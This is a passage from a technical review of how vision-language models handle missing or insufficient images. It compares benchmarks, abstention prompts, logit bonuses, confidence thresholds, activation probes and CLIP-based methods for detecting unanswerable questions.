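| GPT-5 | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 88.8% | 54% |

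OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts such as "Only output an integer", where GPT-5.2 followed the format instead of abstaining. This explains why its rate was so much higher with strict prompts, but not why it rose from 34.1% to 54% with lenient ones. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the test may have changed between the two reports.

Over the same period, the share of ordinary ChatGPT replies that OpenAI classed as deceptive fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. Missing images are probably rare in ordinary traffic, so a large increase in this failure would barely affect the overall figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also estimates deception on prompts representative of real use, so its estimate has the same weakness. In its health evaluation, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when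 information might be missing. This decline is a reason to test each new version of a model for missing images, even if the previous version passed, though the health evaluation isn't an image test.

### The same model on different questions

A model can flag a missing image almost every time on one task and almost never on another. For *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs showing the same scene from different viewpoints. They then removed both photographs and counted how often four open models responded that they couldn't answer without them.

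| Model | Counting (700) | Consistency of the two views (300) | Spatial relations (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 300 | 293 |

All three tasks had a strict answer format, so that alone can't explain Gemma's results. The consistency prompt allowed only "Answer: YES" or "Answer: NO", and the spatial prompt only "Answer: A" or "Answer: C". Gemma broke both formats by answering that the photographs were missing. The counting prompt asked for "only one integer and no explanation", and the explicit ban on explanations may be why the counting results differed. Alternatively, counting questions may lead to guesses whatever the format, since models seldom declined them on VAD-R either. Repeating the counting questions without the ban would show which explanation is right.

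Gemma got about 180 of the 700 counts right without the photographs. The right answer was never zero, so at least a quarter of its replies were invented numbers that happened to be correct. Some of its other replies could have been zero, which is a defensible answer to "How many chairs are visible?" when there is no photograph.

The spatial questions show how accuracy can mislead when images are missing. Without the photographs, Gemma's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 1.7% because it declined nearly every question, while Qwen3-VL-32B's fell only from 85.3% to 63.7%. Asadi and colleagues measure the share of accuracy that a model keeps without images, which was 75% for Qwen and 2% for Gemma on the same questions. A low share can mean that the questions need their images or that the model abstained, so testers need to count abstentions to tell which.

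### Whether this is ordinary hallucination

Asadi and colleagues argue that mirages differ in kind from hallucinations. They describe a hallucinating model as filling in false details within a valid "epistemic frame", such as an object that isn't in the photograph it was given or a made-up citation in an essay. A model that produces a mirage invents the frame itself by treating a missing image as present and basing the conversation on it. They add that a mirage can lead to a correct answer, while people usually think of a hallucination as false.

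One objection is that models also accept false assumptions when there is a photograph. A model that answers "blue" when asked the colour of a teapot that isn't in the photograph does this, just as a model that describes a nonexistent X-ray does. A model can also make up an answer that happens to be correct, with or without an image, for instance by correctly guessing an illegible number in a photograph.

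The boundary is even less clear when a model receives an image but doesn't use it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the term to this case. It compares a model's replies with and without the image to label some of the with-image replies as mirage-like. It offers familiar explanations for them, including expectations drawn from the question's wording and regularities in the dataset. The paper acknowledges that the label is only a proxy, since a reply alone doesn't show whether the model used the image.

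Gemma detected that the photographs were missing in nearly all the spatial questions but hardly any of the counting ones. This is also evidence against a single "mirage mode" that a model enters whenever an image is missing. The results fit better with a tendency to answer that varies with the question and the required format, which VLMs also show when they do have an image.

The evidence so far doesn't establish a separate mechanism. The distinction is still useful in practice, because software can check whether an image was sent but can't easily check whether a label in it is legible.

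### Checking that the image arrived

An application that requires an image should check for one before it calls the model. It should check the final request, after any step that could drop the file, and confirm that the image opens. If the check fails, the application can ask the user to upload the image again. Any text that states the number of attachments should take that number from the same request.

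If images are optional, the application also has to decide whether the question needs one. It should accept "What is the capital of Alaska?" without an image, but not "What is the expiry date on this jar?" A detector like Ray and colleagues' can make this decision from the question alone, though with some errors. In a longer conversation, "this jar" may refer to a photograph from an earlier message, in which case the application must still include that photograph in the request.

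| What went wrong | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The request contains no image | Yes |
| The file is empty or damaged | Yes, if the check tries to open it |
| One of two photographs is missing | Only if the application compares the number with what the user sent |
| The image is completely black | Only with an added test for blank images |
| The software attached another user's image | Only if it compares the file with the original upload |
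| The user chose the wrong photograph | No |
| The software shrank the image until the label was unreadable | Only with a minimum size, and not reliably |
| The photograph is sharp, but the label faces away | No |
| The image arrived, but the model's answer doesn't depend on it | No |

In systems that pass work between several models, the check has to run before every call that needs the image. One model may receive the X-ray and pass only a written request to the next model, which could then invent findings.

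For the last row of the table, Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the model's reply with the one it gives when the image is withheld. They report that a system of heart-imaging models that used such comparisons, along with rephrased questions and other cross-checks, reduced its mirage rate to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. The extra calls add cost and delay, and matching replies to a single question prove little. If a photograph shows two cups and the model would have guessed two without seeing it, the replies match even if the model counted correctly. The comparison is more informative over a few hundred questions with varied answers, because a model that uses its images should often change its reply when they are removed.

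## Prompts and confidence thresholds

When the model does receive an image, a developer who can't retrain it or read its activations can get more abstentions mainly by changing the prompt or by withholding answers with low confidence scores. Both methods are easy to apply, but either can make the model so cautious that it is of little use.

### Three ways to ask

The simplest change to the prompt is to add an option that lets the model abstain. Miyai and colleagues added "None of the above" to absent-answer and incompatible-options items, and "The image and question are irrelevant" to mismatched pairs. They also added the instruction "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly."

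Alternatively, they instructed the model, "If all the options are incorrect, answer F. None of the above." For mismatched pairs, the instruction applied if the image was irrelevant to the question. They also added the extra text to the solvable versions, so its presence didn't reveal whether a question was solvable.

For open questions, He and Chen use a prompt they call judge-then-answer. In it, they tell the model to first "determine whether the visual evidence in the image is sufficient". If the evidence is insufficient, the model writes "Judgment: Unanswerable" and explains why. Otherwise it writes "Judgment: Answerable", followed by a short answer.

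A model generates its reply from left to right, so asking for the verdict first lets it influence the answer. But the model can still write "Unanswerable" and then give a number in the same reply. A developer can prevent this by requesting the verdict alone and having the software request an answer only if the model judged the question answerable. This adds a second request for those questions.

The explanation needs checking separately, because judge-then-answer was one of the two methods that gave a false reason for not reading the distant billboard.

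### The 2024 results

Miyai and colleagues compared the added option and the instruction with a baseline prompt that gave no hint. The table shows dual accuracy for the five models discussed earlier.

| Model | Absent-answer: no hint | Option | Instruction | Mismatched: no hint | Option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 39.3% | 31.7% |
| CogVLM-17B | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 9.0% |
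| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 18.3% | 18.2% | 38.8% | 29.8% | 37.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% | 53.4% | 50.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4V | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 57.9% |

On absent-answer items, the added option raised LLaVA-1.5's score from near zero to 38.8% but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 53.2% to 29.9%. The instruction to reply with a letter may explain the drop, since LLaVA-NeXT-34B was already declining many items in its own words, which a letter reply doesn't allow. The option and the letter instruction always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

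The instruction brought LLaVA-NeXT-34B within about eight points of its ceiling on mismatched pairs but did little for CogVLM. Both prompts slightly lowered GPT-4V's score on mismatched pairs. Across the study's seven models and three kinds of item, the instruction beat the option in only 12 of 21 comparisons, so a developer has to try both on the model in question.

In the 2025 version of their work, Miyai and colleagues tried two longer procedures. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in self-reflection, it reviews its own answer. These helped models whose weak point was the language model. Models with a weak image encoder have less to gain, presumably because extra reasoning can't restore detail the encoder never passed on.

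### One instruction, two later models

Hasanov and colleagues tested an abstention instruction on LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5-2B (a 2026 model with 2 billion). Every question already had an abstention option, so the results show the effect of adding the instruction to that option. The instruction tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if a key object is missing, the question makes no sense or the answer needs knowledge that isn't in the image. It ends with "Do not guess or hallucinate an answer."

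| Measure | LLaVA-1.6: without | With | Qwen3.5-2B: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA, answerable questions right | 37.5% | 6.1% | 43.4% | 43.0% |
| UNK-VQA, unanswerable questions declined | 33.2% | 93.8% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Absent-answer, dual accuracy | 24.6% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Incompatible-options, dual accuracy | 37.2% | 50.5% | 41.4% | 55.6% |
| Mismatched, dual accuracy | 53.4% | 52.3% | 31.2% | 44.4% |

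On UNK-VQA, LLaVA-1.6 lost most of its correct answers when given the instruction, but Qwen3.5-2B's behavior barely changed. On MM-UPD, Qwen gained up to 14 points of dual accuracy and lost less than one point of accuracy on the solvable versions.

With the instruction, LLaVA-1.6 declined 97.1% of the unsolvable versions of mismatched pairs, up from 78.1%, but its accuracy on the solvable versions fell from 76.3% to 63.0%. If both new figures describe the same pairs, dual accuracy should be at least 60%, but the reported figure is 52.3%. A stricter pass rule for the dual score could again explain the difference, so the instruction may have helped more here than the table suggests.

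LLaVA-1.6 declined 56.1% of absent-answer items with the instruction, compared with 32.3% without it. None of the instruction's conditions holds for these items, because the object is present, the question makes sense and the image supplies the answer. The model therefore wasn't simply applying the conditions, and at least part of the effect was probably a greater general tendency to decline.

The name of the abstention option also matters. Hasanov and colleagues changed it on UNK-VQA from "Unanswerable" to "The image does not provide enough information", without adding the instruction. The share of unanswerable questions that LLaVA-1.6 declined rose from 33.2% to 46.1%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 32.9%. The harmonic mean of the two new figures is 38.4%, up from 35.2%, but the paper reports 34.8%, so at least one of its figures is wrong. Renaming the option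 "No listed answer is supported by the image" had almost no effect.

### Adding a bonus to the abstention option

A model gives each option a raw score, called a *logit*, before converting the scores into probabilities. Some interfaces let a developer add a constant *b* to the logit of a chosen option. This multiplies that option's odds against each of the others by e to the power *b*, or about 7 when *b* is 2 and 148 when *b* is 5. If *b* is added to the abstention option, the model abstains whenever its highest-scoring answer originally led that option by less than *b*.

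Hasanov and colleagues tried a range of bonuses on LLaVA-1.6. On UNK-VQA, with a bonus of 2, the model answered 29.4% of answerable questions correctly and declined 53.8% of unanswerable ones. These figures were 9.2% and 88.4% with a bonus of 5, and 0.8% and 99.2% with a bonus of 7. The written instruction produced 6.1% and 93.8%, close to what interpolating between the results for 5 and 7 would give. Although the instruction described missing objects and incoherent questions in detail, it made the model hardly more selective than a large bonus applied to every question did.

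A bonus can at least be adjusted. The best harmonic mean in the range was 38.0%, at a bonus of 2. Hasanov and colleagues had chosen a bonus of 1 beforehand, using separate data, and it gave 36.3%.

### Turning a reply into a confidence score

Confidence methods let the model answer first. A program then scores the answer and replaces it with an abstention if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold.

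Suppose the question is how many cups are on the table, and the model gives "two" a probability of 60%, "three" 30% and "four" 10%. The simplest confidence score is the largest of these, 0.6, called the *maximum softmax probability*. For an answer made of several tokens (words or word fragments), a common score is the average of the logarithms of their probabilities. If "12 May" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, its mean log-probability is (ln 0.5 + ln 0.8) / 2, or about −0.46. Values nearer zero mean greater confidence. When the whole answer is one letter, both scores rank the questions in the same order, which is probably why Hasanov and colleagues report identical results for them on all three parts of MM-UPD.

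*Entropy* takes the alternatives into account as well:

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the possible tokens and p is the probability of each. It is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads out. If the favorite has 60% and a single rival has 40%, the entropy is 0.67. If two rivals have 20% each, it is 0.95, although the largest probability is the same.

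For *P(True)*, a second prompt contains the model's own answer and the question "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer True or False." The score is the probability of the token "True". This can help when an answer has several correct wordings. A model may split its probability between "navy" and "dark blue", leaving each with a low probability, but still assign a high probability to "True" for either one.

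*Stated confidence* also takes a second request, but the model replies with a number from 0, a pure guess, to 100, which means certain.

To measure *semantic entropy*, the program samples several replies to the same question with some randomness, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. He and Chen sample ten replies and put two in the same group only if a language-inference model finds that each implies the other. If seven replies mean two cups, two mean three and one means four, and each group's probability is its share of the replies, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is zero. Ten refusals would also score zero, so the program has to check what the replies agree on. Hasanov and colleagues sample only five replies, which allow just seven combinations of group sizes and so leave few places to set a threshold.

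*VL-Uncertainty* also compares replies, but it varies the input between them by rephrasing the question and by altering the question and image together. An answer based on the image should stay the same, while a guess may change.

Scores based on token probabilities require almost no extra computation, but the developer needs an interface that returns those probabilities. Stated confidence and semantic entropy need only the text of the replies, though semantic entropy requires five or ten times as many replies, which matters for a product that handles many requests.

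### What thresholds achieve

Hasanov and colleagues compared most of these scores on LLaVA-1.6. They chose the thresholds on separate validation data to maximize the harmonic mean for UNK-VQA and the average dual accuracy for MM-UPD.

| Score | UNK-VQA, harmonic mean | Absent-answer, dual | Incompatible-options, dual | Mismatched, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 35.2% | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
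| Mean log-probability | 36.7% | 41.3% | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Entropy | 36.7% | 40.3% | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| P(True) | 37.3% | 38.7% | 47.8% | 54.9% |
| Stated confidence | 36.4% | 25.7% | 39.7% | 54.7% |
| Semantic entropy | 36.5% | 36.9% | 42.3% | 52.4% |

Log-probability, one of the scores that need the least compute, worked best on items whose correct answer was missing from the options. With a log-probability threshold, LLaVA-1.6 declined to answer 78.7% of the unsolvable versions, up from 32.3% without it, but its accuracy on the solvable versions fell from 81.1% to 61.6%. Abstention probably rose because, without the correct option, no other option stands out and the model spreads its probability among those that remain.

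On UNK-VQA, the same score raised the harmonic mean by only 1.5 points. LLaVA-1.6 declined 44.8% of the unanswerable questions, up from 33.2%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.1%. Its accuracy was low to begin with, so it was probably unsure about many answerable questions too, in which case low confidence would not separate questions that lack evidence from those that are merely hard.

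The small gains on mismatched pairs are not evidence that thresholds work there. Accuracy on solvable items also rose, from 76.3% to 78.3% with the log-probability threshold, and a threshold can't cause that because it only turns answers into abstentions. Something else must have differed between the two sets of results, perhaps the run or the prompt.

Qwen3.5-2B gained more than LLaVA-1.6 from a log-probability threshold, which raised its harmonic mean on UNK-VQA from 19.5% to 36.5%, its dual accuracy on absent-answer items from 37.7% to 51.1%, and its dual accuracy on mismatched pairs from 31.2% to 54.5%. Its UNK-VQA result was then within 0.2 percentage points of LLaVA-1.6's. Qwen gained more on UNK-VQA because it started lower, having declined only 12.6% of the unanswerable questions without a threshold. A threshold on stated confidence again left dual accuracy on absent-answer items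 almost unchanged, at 37.6%.

Scores based on disagreement did poorly on VAD-R, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. He and Chen found that semantic entropy correctly classified 69.0% of the questions for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 67.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version, while VL-Uncertainty correctly classified 58.7% for each. A better threshold would not have fixed semantic entropy's poor performance, because its AUROC was only about 69% for both models. Asking the same models whether the image was sufficient to answer the question gave 74.7% and 83.4% accuracy and took one short reply instead of ten, although the way VAD-R's questions were selected favors this method.

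The results were even weaker on other datasets. With the 3-billion-parameter model, VL-Uncertainty scored 51.1% on TUBench and 53.8% on UNK-VQA, the same as always choosing the more common label. Semantic entropy scored 52.7% on TUBench and 52.3% on UNK-VQA.

### Why a confident fabrication gets through

When asked "What is in the blue cup?" about the photograph in which the side of the cup hides its contents, a model may give "coffee" a probability of 95% because it has learned that cups on kitchen tables usually hold coffee. The answer's log-probability is then high, and the entropy over possible answers is low. Most of ten sampled answers will be "coffee", so semantic entropy is low too. When asked whether "coffee" is correct, the model draws on the same expectation and will probably put most of its probability on "True".

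Altering the input doesn't help much either. If the answer never depended on what was visible in the cup, rephrasing the question or slightly changing the picture won't change it. Such an answer can even be more stable than answers that do depend on the image.

All these scores measure how confident the model is in an answer, not whether the answer came from the image. They are therefore better at catching made-up answers that vary, such as the different numbers for the distant billboard, than ones that stay the same.

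He and Chen also tested a more direct measure of where the answer came from. They added noise to the image and measured how far the answer's mean log-probability dropped, averaged over five noise patterns. A small drop should mean that the image contributed little. The score classified 50.3% of VAD-R's questions correctly for the 3-billion-parameter model and 46.3% for the larger one, which is no better than guessing. One possible reason is that a fabrication can depend on the image without being supported by it. For example, if the sight of a cup prompts the model to answer "coffee", noise that obscures the cup also makes "coffee" less likely.

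### Setting the threshold from the cost of an error

A threshold that maximises the harmonic mean or dual accuracy takes no account of how much harm a wrong answer does. Effective reliability does, through the penalty c. If the chance that an answer is right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is better than the 0 points for abstaining when

p > c / (1 + c)

A developer can decide how many right answers, c, would make up for one wrong one. The model should answer only when its confidence is above 50% if c = 1, above 75% if c = 3 and above 90% if c = 9. For a question about an expiry date, c might be large.

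Declining may also have a drawback, such as the trouble of taking another photograph. If declining loses d points, the condition for answering becomes p > (c − d) / (1 + c). With c = 3 and d = 0.2, the threshold falls from 75% to 70%.

The rule depends on the actual probability that an answer is correct, and a token probability of 0.75 doesn't guarantee that 75% of such answers are correct. A developer can check this on labelled questions by grouping the answers into score bands and counting the correct ones in each. Suppose 100 answers give the following results.

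| Confidence score | Answers | Right | Points at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 40 | 38 | +32 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30 | 24 | +6 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20 | 12 | −12 |
| Below 0.7 | 10 | 3 | −18 |

A model that gave all 100 answers would earn only 8 points, even though its 77% accuracy would exceed 75%. Giving only the answers that score at least 0.8 would earn 38 points. The 75% rule applies to each answer separately, so the developer should look at the accuracy of answers that score just above the threshold, not the average accuracy of all answers above it.

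The labelled questions also have to include unanswerable ones, in about the proportion users will send. If all 100 questions in the example were answerable and real use added three fabrications to the second band, 24 of its 33 answers (73%) would be right, and the band would then lose points. Fabrications in the top band are a bigger problem, because no threshold can remove them without removing many of the best answers.

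### When few questions are unanswerable

Suppose users send a product 1,000 questions, 50 (5%) of which are unanswerable. The developer adds a judging step with an answer recall of 76.8% and an abstention recall of 96.7%, the rates He and Chen measured for Gemini-3.8-Flash when they asked it for an explicit judgment.

The model declines about 48 of the 50 unanswerable questions, but it also declines 23.2% of the 950 answerable ones, or about 220. As a result, only 18% of its refusals are correct. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the same rates would make 81% of refusals correct.

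| Share of questions that are unanswerable | Deserved refusals, Gemini-3.8-Flash | Deserved refusals, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 90% |
| 28%, as in VizWiz | 62% | 78% |
| 5% | 18% | 32% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% |

GPT-5.4-mini had a lower abstention recall, 89.4%, but an answer recall of 90.1%. When unanswerable questions are rare, the number of refusals depends far more on answer recall than on abstention recall. If 5% of questions were unanswerable, Gemini-3.8-Flash would have to answer about 95% of the answerable ones, without losing any abstention recall, for half of its refusals to be correct.

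Whether the judging step is still worthwhile depends on the penalty for errors. With direct answering, Gemini-3.8-Flash would decline about 11 of the 50 unanswerable questions and 25 of the answerable ones. The judging step therefore prevents about 37 more fabrications but adds about 196 needless refusals. If the model would have answered all 196 questions correctly, the step is worthwhile only when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 5.3 points. If it would have answered a fifth of them incorrectly, that figure falls to about 2 points, because those refusals also prevent errors.

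The real rate of needless refusals may be lower, because VAD-R is harder than a random sample of user questions. A developer can measure the rate by running the judging step on a sample of real questions that people have confirmed are answerable. With 300 questions and a refusal rate near 5%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

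## Using the signal inside a model whose weights are unchanged

Confidence scores, which use only a model's output, can't distinguish a confident fabrication from an equally confident answer based on the image. The model's internal activations may still differ between the two cases. If they do, a developer with access to them could detect or prevent fabrications without retraining the model.

### A direction for answerability

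He and Chen looked for such a difference in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each layer of these models produces an *activation* for every position of the input, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. He and Chen recorded the activation at the last position of the prompt, where the model has processed the image and the question but hasn't written any of its reply.

For each layer, they averaged the activations of the answerable training questions (μ_A) and of the unanswerable ones (μ_U). The *answerability direction* points from the unanswerable average to the answerable one, and dividing by the distance between them gives it a length of 1:

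d = (μ_A − μ_U) / ‖μ_A − μ_U‖

The *projection score* measures how far a new question's activation, h, lies along this direction:

z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here c is the midpoint between the two averages, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and σ is the typical size of the result on the training questions. Questions with positive scores fall on the answerable side, and those with negative scores on the unanswerable side.

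Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for answerable questions and (1, −1) for unanswerable ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The midpoint is (2.5, 1). If a new question's activation is (0.5, 1), it differs from the midpoint by (−2, 0), and the dot product of that difference with the direction is −1.2. If σ is 3, the score is −0.4, which is on the unanswerable side.

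He and Chen calculated one direction from direct answering and another from explicit judgment, in which they asked the model whether the image was sufficient to answer the question. They projected the direct-answer activations onto the judgment direction. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this separated the answerable from the unanswerable development questions with an AUROC of 90.0%, nearly as well as the judgment activations did (92.0%). For the larger model, the figures were 94.0% and 94.5%. Yet when the smaller model answered directly, it declined only 13.3% of the unanswerable test questions.

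The result suggests that the activations carry information about answerability even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The judgment direction might have reflected only the model's preparation to write "yes" or "no", but the model has no such verdict to prepare when it answers directly.

The smaller model's own yes/no judgments were correct on 74.7% of the test questions. A simple classifier trained on its direct-answer activations reached an average F1 of 90.8% on the development questions. However, the classifier was fitted using the correct labels of 1,226 training questions, which the model did not have, and it may have combined cues that the model never combines. Saying that a model "encodes" answerability therefore means only that a simple classifier can recover the labels from its activations.

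### The same kind of probe on other questions

In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had found a similar signal at the model's output. Their method, which later papers call LVLM-LP, uses the scores a model assigns to every possible first token of its reply (32,000 scores in LLaVA). A logistic regression predicts from these scores whether the question is answerable. It multiplies each score by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability.

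The classifier was trained on 20,523 VizWiz image-question pairs and tested on 4,319 others. Its AUROC was 90% to 91% for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, whether the prompt contained only the question, added a hint that the question might be unanswerable, or asked whether it was. Without the classifier, the 13-billion-parameter model's own scores gave an AUROC of 62.0% for the plain question and 79.4% when the prompt asked whether the question was answerable.

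Zhao and colleagues also found that the scores for later tokens were less informative. They attribute this to the model becoming more confident in an answer as it writes it. A detector should therefore act before the reply begins.

He and Chen applied LVLM-LP to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tested it on VAD-R and, without retraining, on two other benchmarks.

| Test questions | Accuracy | Always naming the commoner label | AUROC |
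|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-R | 80.7% | 50.0% | 90.7% |
| TUBench | 50.3% | 51.1% | 57.1% |
| UNK-VQA | 54.5% | 53.8% | 55.6% |

The classifier was useful on VAD-R and nearly useless elsewhere. A badly placed cutoff can't explain this, because the AUROC was low too.

### Relying on the image without having enough evidence

Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, found weak signals even when they trained and tested on the same benchmark. They used an older model, InstructBLIP, and 10,000 questions from UNK-VQA, half of them unanswerable. The table shows results on 2,000 test questions.

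| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Similarity between the image and the question, according to CLIP | 54.3% |
| Confidence in the generated answer | 53.9% |
| Entropy | 53.8% |
| Seven signals combined | 53.0% |
| Activations of the Q-Former, which condenses the image for the language model | 52.1% |
| Best match found by an object detector | 50.6% |
| Fall in confidence when the relevant object is masked | 50.0% |

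The idea behind the last signal is that an answer based on visible evidence should become less likely when that evidence disappears. Kim and colleagues tested it in four steps:

1. InstructBLIP answers the question, and a program records its confidence in that answer.
2. The program works out which object the question is about. If the question doesn't identify one, the program uses the model's answer to help choose the object.
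3. An object detector and an outlining tool find the object, and the program fills it in with the image's average colour.
4. The program measures the model's confidence in the *original* answer again, using the altered image.

Masking the relevant object lowered confidence by an average of 0.143, compared with 0.026 for masking a random region of the same size. The model was therefore relying on the right part of the picture, but it did so for both answerable and unanswerable questions.

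This supports the earlier suggestion that He and Chen's noise-based score failed because a fabricated answer of "coffee" can depend on seeing the cup, even though the cup hides its contents.

The masking pipeline found a usable object for only 54.7% of the questions. It left the other images unaltered, so they scored about zero regardless of their label. The 50.0% result includes these unaltered images, and the signal could be somewhat better on images where the detector works. Among the altered images, confidence would fall by an average of about 0.26 when relevant objects are masked and 0.05 when random regions are masked.

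More complex classifiers didn't help. A small neural network reached an AUROC of 77.2% on its training questions but 51.5% on the test questions, so it had mostly memorised its examples. Answer confidence was one of the best signals in the table, but a system using it could answer only 2.85% of all questions while keeping unanswerable questions to at most 30% of those it answered.

### Knowledge, habits or difficulty

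The results from Qwen and InstructBLIP are less contradictory than they look. He and Chen found the clearest separation in the later layers of the language model, after it had combined the image with the question. Kim and colleagues tested Q-Former activations, which come before the language model, and representations of the question. They acknowledge that InstructBLIP might contain information about answerability that their signals missed.

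The two benchmarks also mean different things by "unanswerable". In VAD-R, most unanswerable questions concern something too small or hidden. In the UNK-VQA subset, annotators gave these reasons:

- 34.9% of the unanswerable questions were hard to understand.
- 23.4% required higher-level knowledge.
- 22.6% concerned something important that was missing from the image.
- 19.2% had several plausible answers.

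A classifier that detects missing visual evidence would be irrelevant to most of these questions. That can't be the full explanation, because answer confidence reached an AUROC of just 55.8% even when Kim and colleagues compared the answerable questions with only those that lacked visual information.

A probe could also succeed by learning biases in a dataset. Zhao and colleagues suspected this in their own results because CLIP, a model that matches pictures with texts and can't answer questions, already separated answerable from unanswerable pairs well. In VizWiz, the blur discussed earlier could be one source of bias. Some of CLIP's success may be legitimate, however, because it can also detect when a question doesn't match a picture.

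This objection is weaker on VAD-R. Probes given only the question or only the image did no better than guessing, so a classifier with an AUROC of 90% must be using both together. It could still have learned a narrow rule, such as declining when the object in the question is very small in the picture. That rule would work for a distant billboard but not for a table with the relevant cell covered. It would be knowledge of one kind of missing evidence, which fits both the success on VAD-R and the failure on TUBench.

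The probe may instead detect difficulty, with unanswerable questions being those the model finds hardest. He and Chen's figures allow a rough check. The unmodified 3-billion-parameter model had a content accuracy of 30% on the 300 test questions, or 90 passes. At most 20 of these were refusals, because it declined only 20 unanswerable questions. It therefore answered between 70 and 90 of the 150 answerable questions correctly and got the other 60 to 80 wrong.

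LVLM-LP's AUROC was 90.7%. It would have been between 73% and 80% if LVLM-LP had only predicted whether the model would give a wrong answer, because it couldn't then have told those 60 to 80 questions from the unanswerable ones. This is good evidence that the signal contains something besides difficulty, though difficulty may contribute to it.

A more direct test would use questions that are hard but answerable, such as counting the people in a stadium stand when every head is visible. If a probe gives these questions the same scores as questions about people hidden behind a pillar, it is detecting difficulty rather than missing evidence. Another useful test would train a probe on the later layers of a recent model using several kinds of missing evidence, then try it on a kind left out of training. Until somebody does this, developers should assume that a probe works only on the kinds of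 question it was trained on.

### Turning a probe into a refusal

LVLM-LP can control the reply as well as classify the question. The model processes the image and the question, and the classifier receives the model's scores for the first token. If the classifier predicts that the question is answerable, the model replies as usual. Otherwise, the program starts the reply with a fixed phrase, and the model completes the sentence. In He and Chen's tests, the phrase was "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because".

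Using the signal requires one small classifier and hardly any extra computation. The developer needs labelled questions and an interface that returns the scores of all possible first tokens, but doesn't need access to the hidden layers. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on the same data, the model improved but didn't perform as well as the classifier.

LVLM-LP's weakness is in explaining its decisions. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it took the correct action on 81.3% of the VAD-R questions, but its content accuracy was only 26.0%, below the unmodified model's 30%. It was one of the two methods that declined to read the distant billboard but wrongly said there was no billboard.

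The published figures also limit how many of LVLM-LP's reasons for refusing can have been valid. The classifier's precision and recall imply that it wrongly declined either 13 or 45 of the 150 answerable questions. The unmodified model answered at least 70 of those 150 correctly, and LVLM-LP was scored correct on 78 questions in total, counting both correct answers and refusals with valid reasons. If it wrongly declined 13, it should have kept at least 57 correct answers, which leaves at most 21 valid reasons for about 105 correct refusals. If it wrongly declined 45, it should have kept at least 25, which leaves at most 53 valid reasons for about 137 correct refusals. In either case, no more than about 40% of the correct refusals had a valid reason.

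The method makes such errors likely because the classifier passes only its decision to the model. The model then has to complete a fixed opening that ends in "because", and "there is no billboard in the image" is a fluent completion. The problem is worse when the classifier is wrong, because the opening commits the model to inventing a defect even if the jar's label is perfectly sharp.

A developer could end the fixed text after "I can't answer this reliably from the picture" and add general advice about taking another photograph. This is safer than giving a false reason, though less helpful than giving a correct one. The developer could instead train a second classifier to predict the cause, using labels such as VAD-R's six types of missing evidence, and choose an opening that names it. This classifier would need testing on images from outside the training set, where LVLM-LP's simpler classification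 already fails.

### A second opinion from CLIP

*CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) adds information from another model, CLIP, instead of reading the VLM's own signal. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder produces an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption similar. CLIP-UP uses Structure-CLIP, a variant that is better at distinguishing sentences with the same structure but different meanings.

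For a multiple-choice question about the kitchen table, the procedure works as follows:

1. A program joins the question to each option separately, as in "How many cups are on the table? Two".
2. Structure-CLIP turns each of these texts, and the image, into an embedding.
3. The program multiplies each text embedding by the image embedding, entry by entry. The result is a *correlation vector*.
4. It places up to four correlation vectors end to end. If there are fewer than four options, it fills the gaps using the embedding of an empty text.
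5. A trained layer converts this long list into one vector of the kind that the language model uses for words.
6. The language model receives the new vector along with the usual image and text.

The entries of a correlation vector add up to the ordinary CLIP similarity, but vectors with the same sum can represent different ways for the image and text to match. For example, (0.6, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.3, 0) both add up to 0.6. The right option's vector should have high values, but if the right option is missing or the question belongs to another image, every option's vector should have low values.

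For an open question, CLIP-UP makes a single correlation vector from the image and the question and converts it with a separate trained layer. Another small classifier detects whether the input is a multiple-choice question, an open question or neither. If it is neither, CLIP-UP adds nothing, so the model behaves as it did before.

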